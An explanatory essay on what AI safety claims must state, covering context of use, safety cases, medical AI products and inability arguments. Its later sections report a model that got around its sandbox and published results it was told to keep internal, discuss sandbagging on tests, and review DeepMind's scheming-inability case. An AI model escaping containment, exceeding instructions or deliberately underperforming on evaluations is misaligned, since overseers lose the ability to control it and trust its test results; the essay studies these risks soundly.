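# Safety claims for AI systems in a specific use, and the evidence needed to support them

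## What a safety claim about an AI system has to state

A safety claim about an AI system is a statement that a named system, in a named use, keeps a named harm below an accepted level. Such claims have become hard to make and check because many AI products now run on a foundation model, which one company trains for general use and other companies build into their own products. The company that trained the model knows how it behaves in tests, but usually knows much less about the setting where it is used, such as the hospital, doctor and patient in a medical use. Safety engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power developed a vocabulary for such claims long before anyone applied it to AI, and most of it applies to AI systems too.

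### One model in three products

The same foundation model could be used in an office assistant that drafts emails and summarises meetings, a tool that listens to medical consultations and writes them up for patients' records, and a chatbot that patients ask about their symptoms and test results.

Both medical products have real counterparts. Microsoft describes its Dragon Copilot as a tool that records the conversation between clinician and patient and drafts a note. In *Introducing ChatGPT Health*, OpenAI describes a chatbot that people can connect to their medical records and fitness apps, and reports that over 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness.

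Suppose the developer announces that the model is safe. An office manager might take this to mean that the assistant will not write abusive emails or show a confidential file to the wrong colleague. A doctor wants to know whether the note gives the dose she spoke aloud, and a patient with chest pain needs the chatbot to send him to hospital. Evidence that the model meets one of these needs does not show that it meets the others, since a model that never writes an insult can still write "fifty" where the doctor said "fifteen".

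| Product | Who uses it | Who can come to harm | A harm to name | Who could catch the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office assistant | An employee | The employer, or people named in its files | A confidential file reaches the wrong reader | The employee, before sending |
| Consultation writer | A doctor | A patient who never touches the product | The patient takes a wrong dose | The doctor, on reading the draft |
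| Health chatbot | A patient | The same patient | A treatable illness goes untreated | Often nobody |

So "the model is safe" leaves three things open: safe for what, for whom, and against which harm.

### Harm, hazard and tolerable risk

The standard definitions come from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually cited as Guide 51, which two international standards bodies wrote for the committees that draft safety standards. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. People discussing AI often speak of a bad output as if it were the injury. A model's tendency to transcribe spoken numbers incorrectly is a hazard. A wrong dose entering the record is a hazardous event, and harm occurs only if the patient takes the drug and falls ill.

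Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. ISO/IEC break the probability down into people's exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chances of avoiding or limiting the harm. These factors can differ greatly between uses of the same model. In a hypothetical example, the model gets a dose wrong in one of every 1,000 texts that mention one. The office assistant rarely handles doses, and nobody takes medicine based on meeting minutes. With the consultation writer, a doctor reads each draft. If she catches nine errors in ten, one in 10,000 notes that mention a dose will record a wrong one, so a group of hospitals that writes 20,000 such notes a week files two wrong doses a week. No doctor checks the chatbot's answers. If patients catch only one error in ten, nine in 10,000 answers that mention a dose mislead them. This is nine times the consultation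 writer's rate, because patients miss more of the model's errors than the doctor does.

ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level of risk that is "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society". Every product carries some risk, so the tolerable level cannot be zero. The level can also change, and under their guide, drafters should review it when new technology or knowledge makes a further reduction affordable. For AI products, this could mean frequent reviews, because the available models change every few months.

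The definition does not specify who decides what is tolerable. In British defence work, the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), a standard for its contractors, reserves that decision for a named accountable person. The contractor supplies the analysis but cannot declare the risk acceptable on the ministry's behalf. The accountable person must judge whether the risk is both tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, which roughly means that any further reduction would cost far more than it was worth.

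The list of harms also varies. ISO/IEC includes damage to property. The Ministry of Defence counts only harm to people, but expressly includes psychological injury, which would cover a chatbot that deepens a patient's depression. A claim therefore has to name the harm it covers instead of relying on the word "safe". ISO/IEC advises against using the bare adjective because the public takes it as a promise of no risk at all. It recommends "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", and "slip resistant" floor covering instead of "safe" floor covering. By the same rule, a developer would replace "safe model" with a narrower description that a tester can check, such as "a model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent".

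### Intended purpose and context of use

ISO/IEC call for identifying the likely users, including vulnerable ones, and then the intended use, before listing hazards. The EU's AI Act has a similar concept, "intended purpose", which the European Commission's *Article 3* (text of May 2026) defines as the use that the provider intends for an AI system, including the specific context and conditions. The provider sets this purpose through the instructions for use and technical documentation, but also through sales material and other statements, so an advertisement can widen it. The intended purpose matters even more in medical device law, because it determines whether a product counts as a medical device and, if so, its risk class.

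Both companies in the example define the intended purpose of their products narrowly. Microsoft states that Dragon Copilot and the Azure OpenAI API, which lets other software use the model, are not intended as medical devices or as substitutes for professional judgement. OpenAI states that ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

A safety claim that covers only a product's intended purpose can be true and still miss much of what happens to patients, because people also use the product in other ways. The context of use is the task, the people who use the product or are affected by it, and the setting in which it runs. A patient who types in his symptoms at midnight and asks whether he can wait until morning is asking for something very close to a diagnosis, whatever purpose the supplier announced. ISO/IEC define "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that the supplier did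 not intend but that follows from readily predictable human behaviour, including that of children, elderly people and people with disabilities. They ask drafters of standards to cover it along with the intended use.

A complete claim about the consultation writer might read: "When general practitioners use version 4 of the tool in English-language consultations with adults and read every draft before filing it, the tool puts a wrong dose into the record in no more than one in 10,000 notes that mention a dose." The claim might not hold if any of these conditions changed. It doesn't cover a paediatric clinic, for example, or a practice whose doctors have stopped reading the drafts. A full assessment would also require working out how often a wrong dose in the record makes a patient ill.

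### The safety case

Assurance means using argument and evidence to give people justified confidence in a safety claim. The best-known method is the safety case. The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, and their use has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). The Ministry of Defence requires contractors to produce a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment".

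*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the three kinds of parts in a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular thing. Evidence is an artefact, such as test results, that establishes facts people can trust. The argument is the rule that connects the two, explaining why the evidence supports the claim.

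The claim above for the consultation writer is that at most one note in 10,000 contains a wrong dose. The argument is that the tool writes a wrong dose in at most one draft in 1,000, and that doctors correct at least nine in ten of those errors. To support the first part, a doctor could check every dose in drafts of recorded consultations against the recordings. To support the second, testers could plant wrong doses in drafts and count how many the doctors find.

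Most of the problems are in the argument, which depends on two assumptions. The first is that doctors will catch the model's own errors as readily as planted ones. The second is that they will read as carefully in the sixth month as they did during the test, which neither experiment examined. Writing the argument out is useful largely because it makes such gaps visible. The Ministry of Defence also wants contractors to do work that could uncover counter-evidence, or evidence that could refute a claim, and lists changes in the operating environment as one source of it.

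The word "environment" does real work in that definition. Dragon Copilot uses filters that, according to Microsoft, detect and block violent, hateful and sexual content and content about self-harm. In an office assistant such a filter is a sensible precaution. In a psychiatric consultation, the patient's account of harming herself may be the most important thing in the note. Unless the product maker has allowed for this, a filter that works exactly as designed could keep it out of the record. The British standard has a note on this type of case: a normal function that causes no hazard in one setting can produce hazardous behaviour when the system moves to a new one. (The psychiatric case is a hypothetical; Microsoft may well have dealt with it.)

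A safety case also has to remain valid for as long as the system is in use. Feakins and colleagues object that safety cases for the most capable general-purpose models tend to rely only on the developer's tests having found nothing wrong by the time of release. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, with testing as one step among many. Lee and colleagues describe a further difficulty for products that run on another company's model. The model may change without notice, so that the version in use is no longer the one that was tested.

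### Testing a model and testing a use

One of the two experiments on the consultation writer tests what the tool writes, and the other tests what people do with it. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University makes a similar distinction between AI safety tests. Its "model safety evaluations" examine only a model's outputs, to determine whether the model is capable of something. Its "contextual safety evaluations" examine the effects of those outputs, for instance on users' behaviour and decisions.

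HealthBench mainly tests outputs. OpenAI created it with help from more than 260 doctors, Healthcare Dive reported, and it grades a chatbot's answers for safety, clarity and how well they encourage the user to follow up with a clinician. A good grade for encouraging follow-up shows that the chatbot recommended a doctor, but finding out whether patients went to one requires a study of patients.

In a study that CSET mentions, researchers compared people who planned a hypothetical biological attack with and without a language model. Differences in the participants' own expertise were more likely to affect the success of their plans than access to the model was. Tests that involve people also have weaknesses, since testers vary in skill and even in mood, and results from different studies are hard to compare. CSET also counts red-teaming, in which testers try to break through a system's restrictions,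 as contextual, which fits its concern with malicious users. But red-teaming a model on its own reveals little about a tool that writes up consultations in a doctor's surgery. For a claim about a particular product, it is more useful to ask whether a test reproduced that product's context of use than whether the test counts as contextual.

### From model provider to patient

Several organisations are involved between the training of a model and a patient's treatment. The model provider develops and supplies the foundation model. A product maker builds it into a product for a particular use, adding its own instructions and filters. The deployer, here a hospital, uses the product, which can benefit or harm the patient. For the product maker, the model is a component, a part supplied for use inside another company's product.

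The EU's AI Act divides this chain differently. In the text published by the European Commission, "provider" covers anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model and places it on the market under their own name. The company that trained the model and the company that built the consultation writer are therefore both providers. The Act has a separate term, "downstream provider", for a company that builds a model into a system, even when the model is its own. But "the provider's duties" can still refer to either company's duties, so it helps to check which company is meant. The terms "model provider" and "product maker" distinguish the two.

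One company can hold more than one position, as OpenAI does by both training the models behind ChatGPT Health and making the product. A use may also have no deployer, because the Act's definition excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes, such as a patient at home. Positions can also change, because under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer that modifies a system's intended purpose can become its provider. This might happen to a hospital that starts using the office assistant in its consultations.

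The evidence for a safety claim is spread across this chain. The model provider knows how it trained the model and when the next update is due, and the product maker knows what it added. Only the hospital can observe whether its doctors read the drafts. Each sector has an assurance regime, a set of rules on who must supply which evidence, and to whom, before and after a product goes into use. Most of these regimes predate foundation models.

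There are four competing views on how to apply them. The first is that only a product in a stated use can be safe or unsafe. The second is that some safety claims hold for the model itself, whatever product contains it. The third is that the model provider is a component supplier that owes evidence to the product maker, and the fourth is the providers' own case against that role. The four views differ on whether test results on a model carry over to a product in use; how much evidence a given harm requires; whether stated purposes, disclaimers and contracts limit what a provider is responsible for; and whether evidence can reach the product maker despite trade secrets and model updates.

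## The view that only a product in a stated use can be called safe

Safety engineers normally assess a system in its context of use. For a self-driving car, that means a stated range of road layouts, speed limits and weather. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this "downstream" safety and contrasts it with the "upstream" work that developers do on a model before anyone has settled on an application, such as checking whether it will explain how to make a bomb. Some researchers think only downstream safety should be called safety. They consider the claim "this model is safe" incomplete unless it specifies a use.

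### Misuse and missing context

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put the view most directly in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an essay for their newsletter *AI Snake Oil*. They attack an assumption they find throughout the field, that safety is something a model has or lacks. On this assumption, companies try to break their models before releasing them, researchers try to make the models' refusals harder to bypass, and policymakers look for an amount of training computation above which a model becomes dangerous. By 2024 policymakers had converged on 10^26 operations, a choice Narayanan and Kapoor consider rather arbitrary.

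Proponents of this view argue that whether a text does harm usually depends on what somebody does with it afterwards. The model receives only the request, and a person with bad intentions can leave out the incriminating part, making the request look identical to an innocent one. The model then has to answer both or refuse both. They conclude that better training doesn't help, because the request doesn't contain the information needed to tell the two apart.

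Narayanan and Kapoor's clearest example is phishing emails. A typical one mentions an urgent deadline and asks the recipient to click on a link. In small tests of their own, they found that language models could write persuasive phishing emails tailored to a particular person from public information. But the malicious part is the web page behind the link, which is not part of the model's input, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

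They make the same point about disinformation. Even if a model refused every request for a false statement, someone could ask it for accurate summaries of news stories and add a misleading frame himself. Research they cite found that true but misleading posts had 50 times the effect of false ones on vaccine hesitancy. With biological weapons, they argue that finding the published information is easy, but getting materials, growing cells without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the result are hard. Most questions a terrorist would ask along the way are ordinary questions about synthetic biology, so a model certain never to help him could not help a bioengineer either.

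Narayanan and Kapoor think developers may be able to fix jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its own rules. But the misuse they have in mind breaks no rule and needs no jailbreak, so they want most defences to sit outside the model, where attackers use its output. Email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses already protect against phishing this way. A company that hosts a model can also review accounts after the fact. This is easier than judging single requests because hundreds of queries from one account reveal more than any one of them.

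They would keep red-teaming but change its purpose. The answer to "Can people misuse this model?" is always yes, so testers should look for what the model newly allows attackers to do, early enough for others to prepare. Regulators should likewise ask how much risk a model adds to what existing tools already allow. In 2024 the authors estimated that this added risk was low for openly released models that find software vulnerabilities, and substantial for those that generate intimate images of people without their consent. Those estimates were for the models of the time, and more capable models could change them without affecting the argument about context.

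The essay has a narrower scope than its title suggests. It is mainly about misuse, including harmless-looking misuse such as students cheating on homework. Narayanan and Kapoor think the argument applies less strongly to bias, accidents and hostile inputs. They exclude overreliance on flawed medical or legal advice, where they say it makes sense to study models. The essay is therefore less useful to a hospital choosing a consultation writer, because the hospital is worried about honest error. A model that drafts notes may also lack context, such as an allergy that another clinic recorded. But the product maker wants the model to have that information and can often supply it, whereas a phisher wants to hide the missing context from the model.

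Some kinds of misuse are also exceptions. Child sexual abuse material is harmful however it is used, and Narayanan and Kapoor want models to refuse to produce it. Memorised copyrighted text is another exception. They also listed non-consensual intimate imagery, but withdrew it when a reader pointed out that a model cannot detect whether the person pictured consented. To prevent such imagery, a model would have to refuse to make any intimate images. Many developers accept that restriction, although hardly anyone would accept a model that refused to write emails.

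The correction is more interesting than the original list because it changes the question from whether a model can prevent a misuse to whether preventing it is worth losing legitimate uses. A model can prevent a misuse it cannot recognise if its developer is willing to block the legitimate uses that look the same. Blocking all emails would be absurd, but many developers block all nude pictures. Bioengineering falls somewhere in between, and whether to block it would depend on how much a given model could really help in the laboratory.

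### A standard that the system could fail

David Manheim reaches a similar conclusion from ordinary engineering practice in *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Engineers specify what a system must and must not do, build it, and check it against the specification before releasing it. The check means something only if the system could have failed it. His example is a metal rod rated to carry a certain load for a certain time within a certain temperature range. A laboratory can test each of these figures, but whether the rod is good enough depends on the requirements of the larger structure, so the same rod can pass for one application and fail for another.

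Manheim finds nothing comparable for language models. Red-teamers look for many known failures, but nobody has decided in advance which results would count as failing or where people must not use the model. He concludes that a model is unsafe if its developer releases it to the public without stating what it can safely do, showing that it met a relevant standard for that use, and telling people not to use it for anything else.

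Several readers objected. One argued that a car with the same rod is equally safe whether or not a safety standard for rods exists. Another pointed out that there is no standard for grizzly bears, yet people can still talk sensibly about when a bear is safe. A third argued that when outside testers tried and failed to get dangerous behaviour out of OpenAI's GPT-4, this was at least some evidence about GPT-4, with or without a standard.

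The rod and the bear show that whether a thing is safe is a different question from whether anyone is entitled to say so. Manheim conceded this and offered a longer title that limits his point to claims: nobody can claim that a system is safe in some specific way unless someone can say what it would mean for it to be unsafe in that way. When a reader replied that everyone would call a system unsafe if it killed 99% of life on earth, Manheim answered that this was already a concrete criterion, though an informal one. He was objecting to developers who call a model safe without having said what they would call unsafe.

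In this form the argument is hard to reject, but it supports the view less than it first seemed to. It requires people to name a failure, which they can do without naming a product. For example, testers could refute the claim "This model does not explain how to make a nerve agent" whatever software the model ends up in. The rod example also fits the view poorly because, as Manheim remarks, nobody knows what a rod is for when it leaves the factory, and it still needs clear standards.

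### Accidents in which no part fails

The older argument for this view comes from accident investigations. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, killing or seriously injuring patients. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) found that one of the software errors implicated in the deaths was also present in another machine, the Therac-20. But the Therac-20 had hardware interlocks, physical devices that stop the machine when it is in an unsafe state, and these limited the damage.

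Leveson and Turner report that the first safety analysis of the Therac-25 left out the software, even though nearly all the responsibility for safety rested on it. Because of that reliance on software, a fault that was contained in another machine was lethal in the Therac-25. The machines had run for thousands of hours in the factory and in hospitals without an accident. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a quality of the system in which people use the software, not of the software itself. They warn in particular against assuming that software is safe in a new system because it has been used extensively in an old one.

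The repair followed the same reasoning. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) insisted on a hardware interlock in addition to corrected software. One of its officials later wrote that the agency could not be certain every software problem was gone, but was confident the added protections would prevent catastrophic results.

Still, the Therac-25 is an imperfect example, because its software was faulty and a better programmer might have prevented the deaths. Leveson and Turner call the coding errors fairly unusual. They write that most accidents involving computers come from flawed requirements, which omit something or mishandle a condition in the environment. People can then be hurt even when the software does exactly what its specification calls for. The inertial reference software of the Ariane 4 rocket caused no trouble there. Engineers reused it in the Ariane 5, which exploded on its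 first flight in 1996.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, apply this tradition to AI. (AUC is a common score for how well a model sorts cases into classes.) One of their examples is a model that allocated extra care to high-risk patients in the United States, using the cost of each patient's past healthcare as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Black patients spend far less on healthcare than others with equivalent conditions, so the model systematically underestimated their needs, even though its developers had been explicitly concerned about bias. A test of how accurately the model handled costs would have missed the problem, because the harm came from using cost to decide who was ill.

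Kroll and colleagues treat benchmark scores, robustness and alignment (training a model to behave as its developers want) as properties of a component. They consider these necessary for responsible design but insufficient to establish safety, even when a foundation model performs most of a product's functions. They also describe the danger of reusing evidence from one system to support another. Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem's successful performance in a military tanker, the KC-46, was sufficient evidence for using it in the 737 MAX-8. The MAX-8 version differed in important ways that pilots did not know about, and a series of fatal accidents followed.

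Evidence may be even harder to carry over with language models. A steel rod is equally strong in any building, but a model's behaviour depends heavily on the instructions, documents, tools and workflow around it, so Lee and colleagues hold that nobody can assess its safety properties apart from them. Sometimes it is also unclear what counts as the model. Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that a model was unable to scheme (roughly, to pursue its own aims without its developers' knowledge). According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the published paper did not specify whether the "AI model" was the language model alone or also included its tools, long-term memory and guardrails. It gave the setting as "internal deployment", without full details of which teams would use the model and for what.

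The general principle is no longer controversial. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes AI safety as depending on how systems interact with users, tools and the rest of the world, as well as on the individual systems. It adds that audits of whole systems and organisations are still uncommon.

### Changing the use, the user and the harm

The view is easier to judge by taking one model and changing one thing at a time. In February 2026 the UK's medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), held a workshop with companies, clinicians, patient representatives and others on where a product's intended purpose ends. *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, published by MHRA, records the delegates' opinions, which are not the agency's policy. The delegates discussed TORTUS, among other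 products. TORTUS writes up consultations, and its maker has declared it a Class I device, the lowest risk class. It is difficult to find the point at which such a tool stops documenting and starts supporting a diagnosis.

Suppose that a patient tells her doctor she is always tired, the doctor mentions a low blood count, and the tool includes both in its summary. A tester can check the summary against the recording. Now suppose the tool adds "probable iron deficiency", which nobody said. To check that, the tester needs further blood results, a specialist's opinion and perhaps some weeks of follow-up. The doctor reading the draft also has to weigh a medical opinion, where before she only had to remember a conversation. Accurate summaries, however many, would be almost no evidence that the tool's added diagnosis is right.

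In practice the boundary is unclear. Picking out what is "clinically relevant" already involves a small medical judgement. The delegates could not tell from the current rules whether telling someone that she is anaemic, rather than that she has low iron, counts as a direct diagnosis.

In another of the workshop's examples, only the user changes. Most people would take a recommendation to walk 10,000 steps as lifestyle advice, but the delegates felt that it could be medical advice when given to a patient on obesity medication. The example shows that identical words can need different evidence depending on who receives them. Evidence that walking is good for most people is probably enough for the general public, but for the patient, somebody should know whether the advice suits a person on that drug at that stage of treatment. The delegates were discussing legal status and had no injury figures,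 so the example does not show that the advice is dangerous.

The rules already take account of the reader to some extent. MHRA notes that even an indicative diagnosis may count as direct diagnosis when a product is aimed at lay users. Most tests of language models do not account for the reader, as *Safe for Whom?* (2025) points out, and their scores often fail to predict how a system performs in real use.

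Errors also differ in the harm they can do. A tool that writes up consultations can produce a clumsy sentence, which slows the next reader by a few seconds. It can also leave a penicillin allergy out of the record, and a different doctor may prescribe penicillin months later. A test that counts errors per note would give the same score to two tools that each made ten errors in a thousand notes, even if the first tool's errors were all matters of style and one of the second's was a missing allergy. The delegates raised allergy errors as a separate case, and thought that connecting TORTUS more deeply to patients' electronic records would make its errors considerably more serious.

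*Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) gives an everyday example. A robot that spills water does less harm in a laboratory than in the home of a person who needs assistance. Participants in the workshop, which the US National Science Foundation supported, disagreed about how to define safety but agreed that the degree of harm depends on context. They counted scale as part of that context, since one bad driver does less damage than a fleet of cars with the same fault.

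### The same product with a different error rate

An invented example puts numbers on this. A tool answers medical questions. It makes a serious error in 1 of 10,000 routine answers and in 1 of 200 answers about dosage. These two rates never change. What changes is the share of questions that concern dosage, *d*, and the share of errors that the reader catches, *c*. The rate of serious errors that get past the reader is then:

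(1 − *c*) × [(1 − *d*) × 1/10,000 + *d* × 1/200]

If 0.1% of the questions in a general information service are about dosage, the tool's overall error rate, before anyone checks its answers, is about 1 in 9,500. On a hospital ward where 40% of the questions are about dosage, the same tool's error rate is about 1 in 485, roughly twenty times as high. The reader also matters, as with the wrong doses in the consultation writer and the chatbot. In this example, clinicians catch 90% of the errors and patients catch 20%, so eight times as many errors get past patients.

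| Questions about dosage | Serious errors per million answers | Errors that get past clinicians | Errors that get past patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 105 | about 10 | about 84 |
| 40% | 2,060 | 206 | 1,648 |

About 157 times as many errors reach someone in the worst cell as in the best. A developer who announced an error rate of "about 1 in 9,500" would be correct for one mix of questions. The test behind that figure would also be a poor guide to performance on the ward, because a sample of 10,000 questions in the first mix contains only about ten on dosage. The tester would have only about a one in twenty chance of seeing even one dosage error.

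The catch rates are less stable than the formula suggests. Delegates at the MHRA workshop described a "reliance bias paradox", in which clinicians come to trust an accurate tool and stop checking its notes. If an update halved the tool's errors, but clinicians relaxed and caught 70% of them instead of 90%, the number of errors getting past them would rise from 206 to 309 per million answers. Patients would be worse off even though the model had improved, and no test of the model alone could detect this.

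Even so, nobody could fill in the table without the two error rates, which describe the tool's own output. A ward could not make any safety claim if it knew its share of dosage questions and how carefully its staff read, but not how often the tool was wrong.

### Which contexts count as the same

Taken literally, this view means that evidence of a product's safety in one hospital does not count in the next. A maker with 200 hospital customers would need 200 studies, and a new records system or a change in staffing could make any of them out of date. Each safety claim would be precise but nearly useless, because the setting would have changed by the time someone established it. Engineers avoid this problem with self-driving cars by arguing that a car is safe across a range of roads, speeds and weather, instead of making a new argument for every street.

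Once a claim covers a range, somebody has to decide what falls inside it. Boeing treated the tanker and the airliner as similar enough, and Kroll and colleagues attribute its conduct to business pressure. A seller always has a reason to treat two contexts as the same. Under British medical device law, the question is whether a change alters the intended purpose. MHRA says that broader diagnostic claims, more influence on clinical decisions and more autonomy may alter it, and may then require a new risk class and a new assessment. These categories are sensible, but they leave plenty of room for dispute, as the delegates' trouble with "anaemic" suggests.

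A more workable test, suggested by the invented tool, is to treat two settings as the same for a given claim if every quantity in the argument stays within values for which there is evidence. Two wards with similar questions and equally careful readers are the same setting, even at opposite ends of the country. If one ward starts sending the answers straight to patients' phones, it is outside the range the evidence covers, although the software is identical. Which settings count as the same depends on the claim. The language of the consultation matters a great deal for a claim about wrong doses, but who can see the screen matters more for a claim about leaks of confidential records.

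This test is only as good as its list of quantities. The developers of the care-allocation model were looking for bias and still did not suspect that cost was the wrong measure. If nobody thinks of a factor, the argument will omit it, and two settings that differ in it will look the same. Someone other than the seller should therefore be able to challenge the list, preferably someone who knows the new setting.

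Kroll and colleagues count procurement, review procedures, incentives and even political and economic forces as parts of an "AI system". If safety emerges from all of these together, a product maker can't call its product safe either, since it doesn't control how a hospital staffs its wards. The usual solution is a conditional claim, like the one about the consultation writer that held only if doctors read every draft.

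But if a conditional safety claim is acceptable for a product, it is hard to see why it should be unacceptable for a model. One such claim would be "With these instructions, on dosage questions of this kind, the model makes a serious error in no more than 1 of 200 answers", and the product maker can check whether the conditions hold. Established industries do something similar. Feakins and colleagues note that safety cases can include analyses of components as well as of the whole system. The accident record shows that safe components do not guarantee a safe system, but evidence about components can still be part of the case.

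The conditions can also be very broad. Narayanan and Kapoor's exception for child sexual abuse material has practically no condition on use, since a model that produces it does harm wherever it is used. In his reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, Cullen O'Keefe argues more generally that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or setting around it.

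## The view that some safety claims hold for the model itself

O'Keefe replied in May 2024 with *AI safety is sometimes a model property*. He grants that Narayanan and Kapoor make several important points, but he objects to ruling out a whole class of safeguards in advance, because he thinks it takes skill and careful thought to tell where each one belongs.

That is advice about where to put safeguards. It leads to a view about safety claims only with the further point that a safeguard inside the model goes wherever the model goes. Suppose a developer leaves the chemistry of nerve agents out of the training data, and tests confirm that the model cannot explain how to make one. The office assistant, the consultation writer and the health chatbot built on that model cannot explain it either, and their makers don't have to establish this again. By contrast, a hospital's rule that doctors must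 read every draft protects only that hospital's patients.

In *Position*, Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) defend a stricter version of the idea. They want developers to treat "capability control", or hard limits on what a model may do, as a separate goal from alignment. Alignment often depends on context and people's preferences, whereas a hard limit should hold even when somebody is trying to break it. Developers can impose such limits by selecting the training data, by changing the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or internal representations, or by putting guardrails around the finished model. It is doubtful whether a limit imposed by guardrails belongs to the model itself. Customers who use the model through the provider's own service normally get the provider's guardrails too, but anyone who has the weights can run the model without them. A claim that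 relies on guardrails is therefore a claim about a system, even if that system serves many products.

### The inability argument

The best case for model-level claims is based on what a model cannot do. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) lists "total inability to cause a catastrophe" as one of four kinds of argument for the safety of an AI system. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes inability arguments from their main alternatives, control and alignment arguments. An inability argument is that the model lacks the dangerous capability. A control argument is that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model had it, and an alignment argument is that the model is unlikely to attempt the harm.

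One can write the three as factors of a single risk. The model must be able to do the dangerous thing, it must try (on its own account or because somebody asked), and the attempt must get past the safeguards:

P(harm) = P(able) × P(tries, if able) × P(gets through, if it tries)

The last two factors depend on who is using the model and what it has access to. If the first factor is zero, they don't matter, so an inability claim can be made without specifying a context.

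In an invented example, a developer thinks there is a 2% chance that its model can break into a well-defended network. If it can, it will try in one deployment in ten. Its attempts would succeed 1% of the time as an office assistant with no internet access, and half the time as a coding agent with internet access and a set of passwords. The risk per deployment is then 1 in 50,000 for the assistant and 1 in 1,000 for the agent. This fiftyfold difference comes entirely from the setting, which the developer could ignore only if it were certain that the model lacked the ability.

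To establish inability, testers try to find the most that the model can do. They give it good instructions, suitable tools, plenty of time and perhaps extra training on the task. If it still fails, an ordinary user who gives it less help should not get any further. Let *a*(*s*) be the model's best possible performance on the dangerous task in set-up *s*, let *U* be all the set-ups in which people will use the model, let *s*₀ be the strongest set-up the testers tried, and let *T* be the level at which performance becomes dangerous. The argument is:

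max *a*(*s*) over all *s* in *U* ≤ *a*(*s*₀) < *T*

The testers have evidence only for the right-hand inequality, and to use it they must assume that the model could not have scored higher. The left-hand inequality is a prediction that nobody will use the model in a stronger set-up than theirs, including one with tools or training that don't exist yet.

### How tests miss an ability

A test can understate a model's ability because it is too short. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone on hard problems for very long periods. During limited use inside the company, the model behaved in ways the existing tests had not captured. In one case it got around the restrictions of its sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and published results that it had been instructed to post only internally. The model took about an hour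 to find a weakness in the sandbox, so a half-hour test would have missed its ability to get out.

OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring, and then restored limited access. It concluded that test conditions will never perfectly match real use. An inability claim requires a test at least as demanding as the most demanding use, not a perfect match. Tests designed for shorter tasks were not demanding enough.

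The model might also deliberately underperform on a test, which researchers call "sandbagging". The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI now recommends that developers track whether models recognise that they are being tested. Sandbagging is a particular problem for inability arguments. Much of their appeal is that a developer who can show that a model is incapable of something doesn't have to show that it is well-intentioned. But if the model can fail on purpose, the developer also needs some evidence about its intentions.

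### What later tools and training add

Even a perfect test describes the model only as it was on the day of the test. Stelling and colleagues note that better scaffolding, the software around a model that helps it plan and use tools, may call for new safeguards even if the model itself has not changed. Further training can also add abilities or restore ones the developer removed. A developer can control who trains the model further only if it keeps the weights private. If it publishes them, its inability claim has to cover any ability a determined stranger might add.

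Some measures of capability can miss such gains. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have proposed that AI companies agree on capability limits and prove that they have adequate safeguards before a model crosses one. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company would base the limits on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts what comes next in a text, combined with other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity does not capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, and that the figures are hard to compare between companies. A model could therefore stay within a perplexity limit even if a better method of reasoning gave it a dangerous ability.

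A careful developer would attach conditions to a safety claim, as in "With these tools and no further training, this model could not do X in tests in March." This is less impressive than "the model cannot do X", but readers can see from it which changes would mean the claim no longer applies.

### The review of DeepMind's safety case

Google DeepMind's case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not scheme is a full inability argument. The company reasoned that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, roughly an understanding of its own circumstances. Showing that the model lacked either one would therefore be enough, and DeepMind's tests suggested that it did.

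Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on this argument. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, they praise it as unusually explicit but criticize both halves. They cite two accidents against the premise that severe harm takes great stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million in 45 minutes after a faulty software release. In both cases, a single bad change got through ordinary controls without anyone hiding it, and a model with permission to make such changes might get one through in the same way.

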